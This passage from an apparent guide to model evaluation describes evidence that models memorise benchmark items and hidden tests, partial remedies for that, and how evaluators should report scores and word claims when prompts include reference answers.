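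*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provided direct evidence that models can recite answer keys. The researchers gave four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions of the same test, in order and with their answers. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced a misspelling of "example". Over many such runs it recited 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their official solutions and 85.4% of OpenBookQA's questions with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9.1% and zero.

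HumanEval therefore provides almost no test of ERNIE without a reference. The researchers recalculated the averages on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last of the four models. This overcorrects, like counting every bug fix with a leaked solution as a failure, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. ERNIE's corrected HumanEval score of 3.66% is therefore a lower limit on its skill, not an estimate of it. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they may have missed items the model remembers less precisely.

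Agents can also remember hidden tests. In the same study, on 9 of 63 command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on 1. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the tests check.

Redacting a prompt does nothing about memory. An evaluator has three partial remedies:

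- Use tasks that are newer than the model. The study of mathematical conjectures compared four papers published after its model's likely cutoff with eight older ones, but DeepSeek has not published an official cutoff date, so the study treats the result as exploratory.
- Change familiar tasks so that the remembered answer is wrong. On 89 coding tasks, such changes lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also be harder, so a model that can't know the originals should take both versions as a control.
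- Let the model continue past its answer and search the output for other test items. Finding them proves exposure, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

### What to publish and how to word the claim

A report on a test with references should allow a reader to redo the comparison for a different claim. That requires:

- the claim, and which parts of the reference count as specification under it
- the exact prompt for every version, including the filler and the planted errors
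- the copy-only score, next to the model's score and on the same scale
- the four counts of tasks passed with both prompts, with only one of them and with neither, or the result for each task and attempt
- the number of tasks, groups of related tasks and attempts, with an interval for each difference
- the adoption rate, with the share of outputs that contained the error when there was no reference
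- whether the model had references of this kind in training, and what the evaluator did to check for remembered answers.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score and adding a table of paired differences. Wang goes further, suggesting that benchmark builders release the results for every question, ideally with several answers to each, so that others can calculate the noise. O'Hare's report classifies every expected item by whether the prompt contained it and whether the answer did. In 11,360 combinations of item and model, the models supplied an item missing from the prompt only three times.

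The wording of a claim should name the condition that produced the score. For the example with 200 bug reports:

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with a suggested fix | "Fixes 60% of these bugs when the report suggests a fix" | "Fixes 60% of these bugs" |
| 45% with names only | "Fixes 45% of these bugs when the report gives the names that the tests use" | "Can fix 45% of bugs it has never seen", without a check for remembered fixes |
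| 15 points between the two | "A suggested fix raises the score by 15 points" | "Copies 15% of its fixes" |
| Adoption rate of 23 points | "Reproduces a planted error in 24% of outputs, and in 1% without the suggestion" | "Solves the other 76% independently" |

If the only available score comes from a prompt with the reference, the claim has to mention the reference and the copy-only score, because the score is hard to interpret without them. For example, a report could say that the model "passes 60% of tasks with a suggested fix, where applying the suggestions unchanged would pass 40%."
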